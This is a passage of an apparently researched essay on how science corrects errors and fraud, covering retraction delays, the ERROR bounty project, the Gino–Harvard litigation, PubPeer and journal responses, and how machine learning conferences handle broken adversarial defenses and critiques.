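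Journals may act faster on honest errors. In the study by Nath and colleagues, retractions for error took an average of 2.0 years, compared with 3.3 for misconduct. Authors were also more likely to retract a paper themselves when the problem was an error. Some had presumably found their own mistakes, so these averages don't measure how quickly journals respond to an outside critic.

A critic who alleges only an error can still fail to get a paper corrected. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), two researchers argue that a study which claimed that certifying oil palm plantations reduces yields mistook temporary declines during replanting for lost production. By their account, the journal refused to retract the study and asked for a rebuttal, which was still under review nearly a year later.

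A retraction can also damage an honest author's reputation, because readers who know that most retractions involve misconduct may suspect it in every case. The author then has a reason to resist retraction even when the critic has not accused anyone.

### Paying people to find mistakes

The ERROR project (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) tests whether critics and authors will cooperate when no one is accused. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, co-founded it in February 2024. He modeled it on bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their products. "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors," he says in Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*.

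ERROR pays specialists to look for errors in the code, statistics and citations of highly cited papers, starting with the social and behavioral sciences. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains that authors must first agree to the check. Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* quotes Elson on the payments. Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors get 250 francs for their help and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

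The early results are better evidence of whether such checks are possible than of how often papers are wrong. ERROR had sent almost 60 invitations by May 2024. In its first case, Russell Poldrack reviewed a paper by Jan Wessel, and both later discussed the process with The Transmitter. The project planned to run for at least four years. One of its main aims is to compare the benefits and costs of funding this kind of work, and the abstract for a 2026 talk, University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*, still listed this as a goal.

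Requiring consent makes the process less hostile, but also limits what ERROR can show. Authors who are confident in their work are more likely to agree, so volunteered papers may have a lower error rate than papers in general. Anyone who invented data can decline. If many authors turn down a paid check that doesn't accuse them of anything, the fear of being wrong may deter them more than the fear of being accused.

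*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes Audit Clinical Evidence, an initiative that checks medical trials for all three problems together. Its first two audits reported 139 "research integrity violations". The flawed trials had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles. Doctors who follow those guidelines need to know that the evidence is unreliable, whatever the cause. But readers can't tell from a combined total how many of the problems were honest errors, and an author who made one may object to the word "violation".

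### What breaks can miss

A critic who ignores intent can also miss fraud. Suppose a paper's authors invent a table showing that their defense is 90% accurate under attack, and a critic then reduces its accuracy to zero. The critic will probably conclude that the authors used a weak attack and never learn that they ran none. Readers will stop trusting the defense, but unlike image sleuths, they will have no reason to check the authors' other papers.

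A more cautious fraudster could also avoid a break by inventing a believable number. If adversarial training gives about 47% accuracy, someone could claim 48% for a slight variation without testing it. A critic who attacked the defense might then measure a similar figure and seem to confirm the result.

Machine learning conferences are poorly equipped to deal with such cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, note that these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and that nothing can compel its authors to withdraw it. They cite Schaeffer's own allegation that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 intentionally suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the paper but was overruled, and the conference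 featured it prominently in the program. This is the accuser's version, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their anecdotes probably have another side.

Their other examples include Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has publicly said that the other author's results were not reproducible. Neither case proves fraud. Results can be impossible to reproduce because someone lost a setting or described the method badly, and outsiders usually can't rule out such mistakes without the original code and the records of each run.

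## Who is rewarded and who pays for publishing a refutation?

A critic can get into trouble even without alleging fraud. Zoé Ziani was a doctoral student at ESSEC, a French business school, when she began to doubt a 2014 paper by Tiziana Casciaro, Francesca Gino and Maryam Kouchaki, which reported that networking for professional gain makes people feel physically dirty. Gino was a well-known Harvard Business School professor who studied honesty. Her case is the best-documented example of how a refutation can harm both the critics and the person they criticize.

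### A doctoral student's doubts

Ziani was also studying networking, and her adviser insisted for more than a year that she build on the paper. In *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case*, Ziani (2023) writes that she at first suspected only that the authors had cherry-picked their results. When she said so in 2018, her adviser dismissed the concern and implied that she was making a very serious accusation.

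Ziani kept investigating and concluded that the first study's p-value was too low for cherry-picking to explain. If there is no real effect, someone who tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 5%, but only about a 0.002% chance of getting one below one in a million. Several of Gino's other papers also combined implausible theories with large effects and very low p-values.

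Ziani put her criticism of a published paper in her dissertation. According to the part of her statement reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *And yet more on data manipulation affair* (2023), the three members of her committee never engaged with the criticism and repeatedly suggested that a dissertation was no place to criticize a published paper. Two of them refused to approve the dissertation until she took the criticism out. This is Ziani's account, and her advisers may have thought they were protecting her, since a new graduate has to find a job in the field she is criticizing, but that would mean they expected the field to punish her.

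### Harvard's investigation

In 2021 Ziani repeated the study and found none of the reported effects. She and a colleague took their concerns to Data Colada, whose three bloggers had doubted Gino's work since 2014. That July, the bloggers privately told Harvard Business School about anomalies in four of Gino's studies.

The school's investigation took 18 months. An outside firm found further alterations that the bloggers had not reported, and a committee of three professors concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct. In June 2023 the dean, Srikant Datar, put her on unpaid leave for two years. Data Colada then published its evidence in four posts, nearly two years after its private report. Journals have retracted all four papers. They had already retracted one, which Dan Ariely co-wrote, in 2021 because of faked data in a different experiment.

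Gino denies falsifying any data. She told the committee that she or her assistants might have made honest mistakes, or that someone with access to her files might have tampered with them. The committee rejected both explanations. In *Francesca v Harvard* (2023), Gino described watching her career "being decimated" and her reputation "completely destroyed". Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. She was the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

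Gino's co-authors suffered too, although Data Colada says that, as far as it knows, none of them helped collect the suspect data. A group of them started a project in which more than 140 collaborators traced the data behind their papers with her. They found 56 papers for which Gino had helped collect data. For about 60% of these, none of the co-authors who responded had access to the raw data, so they could not easily show that their work was sound.

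### The lawsuit

On 2 August 2023, Gino sued Harvard, Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million. Among other things, she alleged that they had defamed her, and that Harvard had broken her contract and discriminated against her because of her sex.

| Claim | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gino against Data Colada, for defamation and related wrongs | Dismissed on 11 September 2024 |
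| Gino against Harvard and Datar, for defamation and invasion of privacy | Dismissed on the same day |
| Gino's eight remaining claims, including breach of contract and sex discrimination | Judgment for Harvard without a trial on 2 November 2026; Gino has asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim |
| Harvard against Gino, for defamation involving an allegedly falsified file | Pending |
| Harvard's request for sanctions over evidence that it says Gino destroyed | Pending |

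The defamation claims failed largely because Gino was famous. She described herself in her complaint as internationally renowned, so the judge, Myong Joun, treated her as a public figure. Under American law, a public figure has to show that the people being sued knew their statements were false or seriously doubted them. Joun also noted that the retraction notices Harvard requested disclosed their evidence in detail and did not directly accuse her, as Reason's *Prof. Francesca Gino's Libel Claims Against Harvard Business School and Data Colada* (2024) reports. Publishing the evidence therefore helps protect a critic. Someone who accuses an obscure researcher has less protection, because a private person usually has to prove only that the critic was careless.

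Winning can also be expensive. The bloggers needed 13 months to get the claims against them dismissed, and in American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers. A group that included Simine Vazire, who later retracted the deadlines paper as editor of *Psychological Science*, raised more than $370,000 for their defense. A sleuth with no following probably couldn't raise that much.

The suit also took time from the bloggers' other work, which is partly why their analysis of the deadlines spreadsheets did not appear until 2026. But they kept publishing, and Data Colada's list of posts on *Fake data* includes a fifth installment of the Gino series, dated 10 November 2026.

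Joun's ruling of 2 November was a summary judgment, which a judge can give when no reasonable jury could decide for the other side. He found that Harvard had substantial evidence for its decision at the time. According to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, Joun stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. He also wrote that the school's adoption of a new misconduct policy as it began looking into her work deserved scrutiny for its timing, but he found no proof that the school had designed the policy to target her.

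By the end of November, Gino had not filed an ordinary appeal, and the court had not entered a final judgment. She had asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim or, failing that, to refer it to Massachusetts' highest court or allow an immediate appeal. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) set out her arguments in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She argues that Joun deferred too much to Harvard, whose own rules require "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct, a higher standard than the federal one. She also argues that three of the four papers were too old to investigate under Harvard's six-year limit. Harvard counted them because she had cited them more recently.

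Harvard's claim against Gino involves a spreadsheet. In October 2023 she wrote on her website that she had found the correct data for one of the disputed studies, and that it matched the published results. Harvard copied her laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. Its expert found the spreadsheet only in the 2024 copy, while the 2021 copy had a different file with the same name in the same folder. Excel's record showed that the spreadsheet was last saved in September 2023, but its file date on the computer was July 2010. The expert concluded that someone had backdated it.

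Simonsohn (2026) explains this evidence in *Metadata Falsificada* and quotes Gino's sworn reply that the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her former office. Simonsohn is not a neutral source, because Gino had sued him, but he links to the court filings so that readers can check his account.

Andy King was subpoenaed in the case even though he had nothing to do with it. He had accused another Harvard Business School professor of misconduct. In *A new episode in the Francesca Gino case* (2026), he describes how a constable brought the subpoena to his door and Harvard's lawyers then questioned him for hours, on camera, about his career, emails and LinkedIn posts. A lawyer later told him that in such a case, one side may try to show that similar situations led to different treatment.

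### Threats, insults and advice to keep quiet

Critics also face threats outside the courts. In January 2019, Data Colada was about to publish a post with evidence that somebody had faked data for a paper on whether people in dark rooms worry less about catching a disease. The day before it was due, the team received an email that they took to be a possible death threat. Simonsohn (2024), in *The Impersonator*, writes that the team spoke to the police, the FBI and their families about the post, then postponed it indefinitely.

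Data Colada published its evidence in June 2024, after the University of Toronto had revoked the PhD of the paper's first author, Ping Dong. The university had found it likely that she fabricated data in her thesis. Simonsohn stresses that the team does not know who sent the threatening email. The journal had already retracted the paper in 2018, but its notice mentioned only one, relatively innocent-sounding anomaly, so readers waited more than five years for the rest of the evidence. The threat also made the team more cautious about contacting authors. Data Colada normally sends drafts to all the authors it criticizes, but here it contacted only Dong's co-author, who had not collected or analyzed the data.

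Insults are more common. In 2016 the psychologist Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, used the phrase "methodological terrorism" in a draft column about online critics, but dropped it from the published version. She complained more broadly that critics were attacking people in public with no editor to restrain them, and some critics surely are unfair. But a phrase like that also makes it harder for a junior researcher to report a simple mistake.

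Grove quotes a sleuth who says that people often call them failed scientists, frauds or malicious. The cancer researcher Carlo Croce sued David Sanders of Purdue University for libel after Sanders pointed out suspicious images in Croce's papers, but Croce lost. Journals later retracted many of those papers. Croce's university removed him as chair of his department but found that the lapses in how he ran his laboratory did not amount to misconduct.

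Friends can discourage critics as well. In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that one conversation with a gay canvasser could lastingly change voters' minds about same-sex marriage. David Broockman, another graduate student, doubted LaCour's data. He later told *New York* magazine that friends and advisers had urged him to stay silent because people might come to know him only as an accuser.

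In May 2015 Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow posted their evidence anyway. LaCour's data closely resembled those of an older national survey, and the company he said had run his survey knew nothing about it. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did so within days. LaCour admitted lying about his funding and payments to participants, but stood by his findings.

Broockman's career didn't suffer. He started as an assistant professor at Stanford that summer, and in 2016 he and Kalla published their own canvassing experiment in *Science*. But he had secured the Stanford job before he went public, and he had unusually strong evidence. The advice may still have been sensible for someone with a less secure position or weaker evidence. Nobody knows how many students take the same advice.

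### Prizes and a $2.63 million payout

Some sleuths now receive public recognition. Elisabeth Bik, who led the survey of duplicated images in 20,621 papers, won the 2021 John Maddox Prize, which honors people who defend science in the face of hostility. In 2024 she won an Einstein Foundation Award worth €200,000. She told the software company Alation in an interview that she could now do the work full-time without worrying about money. Few other sleuths are in that position. Mu Yang, for example, spends up to 30 hours a week on image sleuthing on top of her job at Columbia.

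The largest known payment went to Sholto David, a British biologist who works at a biotech company. In 2024 he wrote a blog post about duplicated images in papers by senior scientists at the Harvard-affiliated Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. He had found problems in 57 papers. Some of them had supported applications for government grants, so he could sue.

The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, people and organizations that get federal money by making false statements. The Department of Justice investigates, and if the government recovers any money, the person who sued can receive up to 30% of it. David filed his claim in April 2024. In December 2025, Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million without admitting fraud. David received $2.63 million, or 17.5%, before fees and taxes. Most of the rest went to the National Institutes of Health, which had funded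 the research.

David told Grove that he had not started for the money. By then he had written more than 6,000 comments on PubPeer, and he planned to continue. His success may encourage others to sue, but few will be able to. The law applies only if false statements helped someone get US federal money, and those who made them must have known they were false or been reckless about it. A critic who finds an honest coding error or corrects a privately funded study cannot sue under it.

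### Awards for breaking defenses

The rewards look different in machine learning. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven defenses. The paper mostly showed other people's papers to be wrong, and it won a best paper award in 2018 at ICML, one of the field's leading conferences. Ziani's committee, by contrast, did not want a critique of one paper even as part of a dissertation.

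Breaking defenses also seems to have helped people's careers. Nicholas Carlini began this work as a doctoral student at Berkeley and then joined Google. Florian Tramèr led the attack on thirteen defenses as a doctoral student at Stanford and is now a professor at ETH Zurich. Their critiques clearly did not end their careers, but it is hard to say how much the breaks helped, because both have also done other influential work. They are also among the most successful attackers, and people who tried this work and gave up are much less visible.

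Researchers whose defenses were broken have mostly reacted calmly, at least according to the attackers. Nearly all the groups whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke accepted the results, and even the SABRE team, which defended its methods, kept sending Carlini new code. These accounts cover only what people said to the attackers directly, so they don't show whether an annoyed researcher later gave an attacker a harsh anonymous review.

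The award for the 2018 paper may also be a poor guide to the prospects of a smaller critique. Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses at once and identified a mistake that the designers of future defenses could avoid. A student who finds a bug in a single paper has done useful work but is unlikely to win a prize for it.

### Rewarding accusation

Rewarding critics can also encourage bad criticism. The economists Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Mauricio Romero surveyed editors of economics journals and found them much more willing to publish a replication that overturned a result than one that confirmed it. This preference makes some sense, because a confirmation adds less new information, but it also gives a replicator who needs a publication a strong reason to keep looking for an analysis in which the effect disappears.

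Publishing only refutations also distorts what readers see. Suppose critics check 100 papers, of which 20 are wrong. They refute 16 of the wrong papers and mistakenly refute eight of the 80 sound ones. If journals publish only the refutations, readers will see 24 refutations, a third of them mistaken, and none of the 76 confirmations. The Institute for Replication tries to avoid this problem by publishing its teams' reports whatever they find.

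Attackers of machine learning defenses have a similar incentive, because a successful break makes a better paper than a failed one. But other researchers can rerun a break, so a false one is easier to expose. The more serious problem is that failed attacks are less likely to be published, so readers learn less about the defenses that survived.

Large rewards for fraud claims raise a further concern. If an accuser gains R when the claim succeeds and loses c when it fails, and it has a probability p of succeeding, the accuser can expect to come out ahead when

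$$p > \frac{c}{R+c}$$

If a failed claim cost $100,000 in time and legal fees, a $2.63 million reward would make it profitable on average to bring a claim with only a 4% chance of succeeding. This calculation leaves out the harm to an innocent researcher. In a discussion of Ziani's statement, one reader warned that a prize for whistleblowers could produce false accusations and leave innocent people paying to clear their names.

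The False Claims Act has some safeguards. A claim begins under seal, so the suit itself stays secret while the government investigates, and the accuser gets nothing unless the government recovers money. David's case did not stay private, though, because he had already published his evidence, which at least let other people check the images.

Smaller bounties carry less risk. The ERROR project pays a reviewer at most 3,500 Swiss francs, so David's payout was about 600 times as large. The project's bonus for serious errors gives reviewers some reason to exaggerate, but they also get a fee for the review itself. Without payment, the people most likely to check a paper are those who enjoy the work, can afford to do it for free or have a grudge against the author.

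## Where can a critique be published, and what does it change?

Anyone can publish a critique on a blog, but only the journal that published an article can attach a notice to it. Most machine learning papers appear at conferences that have no procedure for attaching notices.

| Channel | Who decides whether it appears? | How soon? | Do readers of the original see it? | Can it change the record? |
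|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or comment to the journal | The editors | Usually months | Only if the journal links the two | Only if the editors then issue a notice |
| PubPeer comment | Moderators, who don't judge the science | Soon after posting | Only if they look there | No |
| Blog post | The critic | At once | Only if they search for it | No |
| Complaint to a university | The university | Often more than a year, if ever | Usually not | Indirectly, if the university asks for a retraction |
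| Expression of concern | The editors | Months or years | Usually | It warns readers but withdraws nothing |
| Retraction | The editors | Often more than a year | Usually | Yes |
| arXiv paper | The critic, after light screening | Within days | Only if they search for it | No |
| OpenReview comment | The critic, while comments are open | At once | Only if they open the paper's review page | It can affect acceptance, but not an accepted paper |
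| Conference paper | Reviewers | Months | Only if they search for it | No |

Researchers use the website arXiv to post papers without peer review. OpenReview is the site where ICLR and some other conferences show their reviews.

### Letters to the journal

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the rules of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields. Only 207 (63%) accepted critiques of published articles in any form. About two-thirds of the options they offered, such as letters and web comments, had a length limit, typically 1,000 words. A third had a time limit, and the median limit, where the journal gave a number, was 12 weeks after publication. *The Lancet* allowed 250 words and two weeks, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words and three weeks.

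Time limits like these would exclude slow work such as the cancer replications or Data Colada's analysis of the deadlines paper. Some journals make exceptions. *Neurology*, for example, had an eight-week limit but waived it for critics who reported possible errors in the data or analysis.

Hardwicke and colleagues then checked 2,066 articles from 2018, about ten from each journal that accepted critiques. By 2021, only 39 of the articles (1.9%) had a critique linked from their web page. These 39 articles had 58 critiques between them. A typical critique was 251 words long and appeared about four months after the article. Only seven contained any new data or analysis. The original authors replied to 44 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their main claims still stood. Two critiques led to a correction.

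A figure as low as two out of 58 isn't very surprising, because 45 of the critiques were at least partly about how to interpret the results, and a journal wouldn't normally issue a correction over a difference of interpretation. But a 250-word letter with no new analysis is unlikely to settle a dispute.

Journals' willingness to publish critiques varies widely by field. All 15 journals in clinical medicine accepted them, compared with ten in psychology, seven in computer science and three in economics. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* (Brewin, 2023) also describes critique in the journal that published the original article as well established in medicine but rare in psychology. None of the economics or computer science articles in the sample had a linked critique. This is weak evidence for economics because the sample contained only 30 articles from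 that field. Critics in both fields also often write full papers instead of letters.

Some journals also charge critics. Allison, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *A tragedy of errors*, describe spending 18 months trying to correct papers on obesity and nutrition. They wrote to authors or journals about more than 25 serious errors and found at least a dozen more, then stopped because the work took too much time. One journal offered to publish their letter for a "discounted" $1,716 or let them post an online comment instead. The fee at another journal from the same publisher was $2,100.

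The project began with a paper that had overestimated effects on children's weight more than tenfold, and its authors chose to retract it. In another case, Allison and colleagues obtained the raw data and sent the journal a letter within two weeks, but the editors took 11 months to accept it and decide to retract the paper. A different journal commissioned a statistical review, which confirmed the error, and asked the authors to retract. When they refused, the journal published their response and a summary of the reviewers' criticisms instead.

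Writing to the authors first didn't always save time. In one case, the journal accepted the critics' letter within three weeks. The authors then promised a reply, and the critics asked the journal to hold the letter so that the two sides could work together. Ten months after the critics had found the error, nothing had appeared. These are the critics' own accounts of papers that happened to catch their attention, so they don't show how journals usually behave.

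Editors also have a reason to avoid criticism of papers they chose to publish. In *World’s top journals ‘limiting critiques’*, Hardwicke told Times Higher Education that he would like journals to appoint an independent editor to handle critiques, corrections and retractions.

### What happens after a PubPeer comment

PubPeer has no word limit or deadline, and critics can stay anonymous. According to PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, comments may contain only facts, logic and information that anyone can verify. The site alerts a paper's authors but does not review comments scientifically.

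For *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) collected comments on 17,244 articles up to January 2020 and checked which articles had later received a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction. They sorted the comments by keyword, and the results matched a manual check about 88% of the time.

| What the comments reported | Articles | Share with a notice from the journal |
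|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data or images | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Publishing fraud, such as plagiarism | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Flawed methods | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |
| Disagreement about methods, results or interpretation | 2,539 | 4.3% |

Journals had issued a notice for 21.5% of the articles in the first four rows. A correction came 296 days after the comment and a retraction after 541 days. Because of this delay, the figure for recent articles was bound to rise. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimate that it would reach about 34% for articles from 2019 if the earlier trend continued in a straight line.

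Nobody checked whether the complaints were right, so some of the four in five suspect articles that journals didn't act on may have had nothing wrong with them. But unfounded complaints can't easily explain why journals differed so much, with the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* acting on 38% of its suspect articles and *Oncotarget* on 13%.

Bishop (2026), in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, took 800 articles with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn from 2021 to 2025, and looked for earlier comments on PubPeer. She had expected to find them for 10% to 20% of the articles, but found them for 58%. Together, ten people with stable names or pseudonyms had written the first comment on 27% of the articles.

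The two results are compatible because most comments don't lead to a retraction, but most retractions of highly cited papers follow a comment. This doesn't prove the comment caused the retraction, because the same critic may have written to the editor, or someone else may have found the problem independently. In a small study for the Peer Review Congress, Elizabeth Wager and her co-author found that editors didn't know about the PubPeer comments on their articles, although they had corrected three of the articles and issued expressions of concern about two others. Bishop estimates that a publisher could check all new comments in about 40 minutes a day.

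### What persuades a journal to act

Editors can correct an article, retract it or publish an expression of concern, which *Concern noted* (Vaught, Jordan and Bastian, 2017) defines as a notice that draws attention to a possible problem without being a correction or retraction. Editors can publish one while they wait for a university to investigate.

Journals are much more likely to act when an official body has found misconduct. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite two studies of such cases, in which journals had issued notices for 83% and 73% of the articles. The comparison with PubPeer is uneven, because official investigators had already confirmed these problems. Even so, journals had issued no notice for roughly a fifth of the articles.

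A failed replication has much less influence than evidence of tampering. Simine Vazire, the editor of *Psychological Science*, told Retraction Watch that the new deadlines experiment alone was no basis for a retraction. The journal retracted the original paper 44 days after the Data Colada team sent her its evidence of tampering. By then one of the paper's authors had also asked for a retraction, which removed the obstacle Allison and colleagues met when authors refused one.

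Vazire's position is reasonable, because an honest, competent study can get a positive result by chance, and about half of the papers that SCORE tested did not replicate. If journals retracted every such paper, readers could no longer tell false data from bad luck. But if a journal does nothing, people who read only the original will not know about the new evidence. One compromise is an expression of concern, like the one the *Journal of Marketing Research* issued in 2024 about the replicability of a 2008 paper that Dan Ariely co-wrote. A link to the replication would also inform readers and would imply less about the authors.

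Even ordinary corrections are slow. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) found that corrections from 1993 to 2014 took 136 days at *Science*, 232 at *PNAS* and 233 at *Nature*.

### Critiques of conference papers

Machine learning conferences can't follow any of these procedures because they have no editors who can retract a paper. In their proposal for a refutations track, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a trusted outsider can't attach a correction either, and that authors rarely withdraw a paper, even if they admit the mistake.

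ICLR lets anyone comment on OpenReview while reviewers are considering a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. Schaeffer's complaint about an ICLR 2025 submission apparently persuaded the area chair, but ICLR still accepted the paper.

Many critics use blogs or social media instead. This is fast, and a good post can be as careful as a paper, but nobody has to review it and it may disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues call the result "digital frontier justice", in which a critic's follower count can matter more than the evidence. A false accusation may spread quickly, and authors can dismiss a correct one because their paper passed peer review and the criticism didn't.

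Some critiques never become papers. In 2024 Liu and colleagues proposed a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) and reported that it beat the usual one. A researcher named Jordan found that they had not tuned the usual optimizer properly, so the comparison was unfair. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper about this, and he never documented the finding outside Twitter. Someone choosing an optimizer could easily read the original paper and miss the problem.

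The main conferences do publish large critiques. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, and concluded that many of the new methods were not real improvements. Their paper won an award. But some of the papers they examined were six years old, so other researchers had already spent years building on them.

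### What does an arXiv break change?

A break posted on arXiv reaches specialists within days but doesn't change the original paper. For example, "Privacy for Free", which won an award at ICML in 2022, claimed that a way of shrinking a data set also protected the privacy of the people in it. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied on arXiv that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove. The conference has no standard way to put their reply next to the paper. Broken defenses also stay in the proceedings without any warning, and can still attract users who think they work.

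Specialists have partly solved this problem for themselves. For example, a new attack can lower a model's listed robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. But this helps only readers who know to check the leaderboard, and it covers only the models listed there.

Limited citation evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that critiques get much less attention than the papers they criticize. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) argued that classifiers can be fooled because they rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice. The online journal *Distill* published a critique, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", which has 2% as many citations as the original.

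This is one example, and it concerns a theory rather than a broken defense. If the original had 3,000 citations, 2% would still be 60, which is respectable for a short comment. Most people who cite the original don't cite the critique, but they may know about it and still be right to rely on the original. They may also be citing the original for reasons that the critique doesn't affect.

Total citations are an even worse guide to whether people still trust a broken defense, because each paper that breaks it also cites it, and later papers may cite it as an example of a failure. To measure that trust, someone would have to compare the sentences around citations written before the break with those written after it.

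Retraction doesn't undo earlier citations either. The 800 articles in Bishop's sample each had at least 100 citations, or at least 80,000 in total. Some of those may mention the retraction, but many authors must have relied on a paper before anyone warned them about it. An earlier warning would have helped them more, even if it was weaker than a retraction.

### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a trial. Researchers would submit critiques of earlier research, including their own. Reviewers would check that each critique was correct and constructive and that it addressed a central claim. They would also consider how influential the original paper was and how much the critique changed people's understanding. The original authors could respond during the review, and the conference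 would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticized.

They chose a broader name than "reproducibility" because a result can be fully reproducible and still misleading. For example, some papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. The results followed from the assumptions, but the experiments trained each new model only on the previous generation's output. Critics found little or no deterioration when models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data.

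One objection to a separate track for critiques is that conferences already accept good ones, including the award-winning paper on reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to critiques or have ties to the people being criticized. They compare their proposed track to NeurIPS's track for data sets and benchmarks, which the conference created partly because its main track gave people too little incentive to do that work. The comparison supports creating a track for critiques, but it doesn't show that papers published there would have the prestige of main-track papers.

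The track might also attract trivial or hostile submissions. The organizers of an earlier NeurIPS workshop on bad practices in the field warned in their call for papers, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018), that it was "not a venue for settling scores". Schaeffer and colleagues rely on strict standards and the criticized authors' right of reply to keep such submissions out.

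Refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a bug that Fort found in the first attack on his defense. If he had been able to reply during review, he might have found it before the critics posted their paper.

Finding reviewers is a harder problem. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say there are too few qualified reviewers. Checking a refutation properly means understanding two papers and often running code from both. The emphasis on influential work would save effort but leave out the student who finds a fatal bug in an obscure paper.

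*The illusion of peer review*, a blog post by a machine learning researcher, suggests the more radical solution of requiring a team to reproduce another paper still under review before submitting its own. This would provide more checks and probably reduce the number of submissions, but one reader objected that conference schedules are already tight and asked how to ensure that the assigned team had the resources.

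### Has any conference adopted it?

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers, but no leading machine learning conference appears to have created the proposed track by late 2026. The closest is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, due in December. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published results. In its announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), the conference acknowledges that people get little reward for this work because the field emphasizes novelty, and says that failing to reproduce a result is as valuable as confirming it.

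According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) must accept a critique before critics can submit it to the conference's reproducibility track. The critique appears in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS, although the critics present it at the conference. It must concern papers published since 2025, so a new attack on SABRE, which was published in 2024, would not qualify.

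The track could include some breaks, since it covers whether published claims hold in new settings as well as whether the original numbers can be reproduced. But the call focuses on reproducibility, and many breaks show that a better attack succeeds without challenging the original numbers. The call also has no provision for linking a failed reproduction to the original paper.

Since 2022, ICLR has offered a less formal option, a track for blog posts, which may point out shortcomings in earlier work. Reviewers select the posts, and writers could also present theirs as posters at the 2026 conference. Writers have to declare any positive or negative conflict of interest with the authors they discuss and may not use a post to advertise their own papers. Jordan's finding about the optimizer would fit this format well, because a short post with one fair comparison could explain the whole problem.

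## Why do attackers and defenders rarely work together?

If attackers and defenders tested a defense together before anyone made claims for it, fewer critiques would need a venue. In machine learning they rarely do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many of those tests involved the defense's designers, but author lists and acknowledgments give a rough idea.

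### Contact without collaboration

Attackers often talk to the people whose work they attack. Tramèr and colleagues offered the designers of all thirteen defenses they broke either code or altered inputs to check the results, but only after finishing the attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that adjust to each picture as it arrives. They thank the designers for answering questions, but the designers did not help write the paper.

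Stanislav Fort did more to help his attackers than most defenders do. He found the bug in the first attack on his defense, discussed the defense with the attackers, and commented on their draft. The corrected paper by Zhang and colleagues is a collaboration, but between two groups of attackers who had been working separately on the same defense.

The clearest example of a joint paper concerns SHIELD, a defense that compresses pictures to remove an attacker's changes. *Shield* (2018) claimed to stop up to 98% of attacks by someone with limited knowledge of the system. A year later, at least three of its designers tested it again with Cory Cornelius of Intel, who was new to the project. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and SHIELD then classified only 17 of 1,000 altered pictures correctly.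 This wasn't strictly a break, because SHIELD's designers had never claimed that it would withstand such an attacker.

### Five explanations

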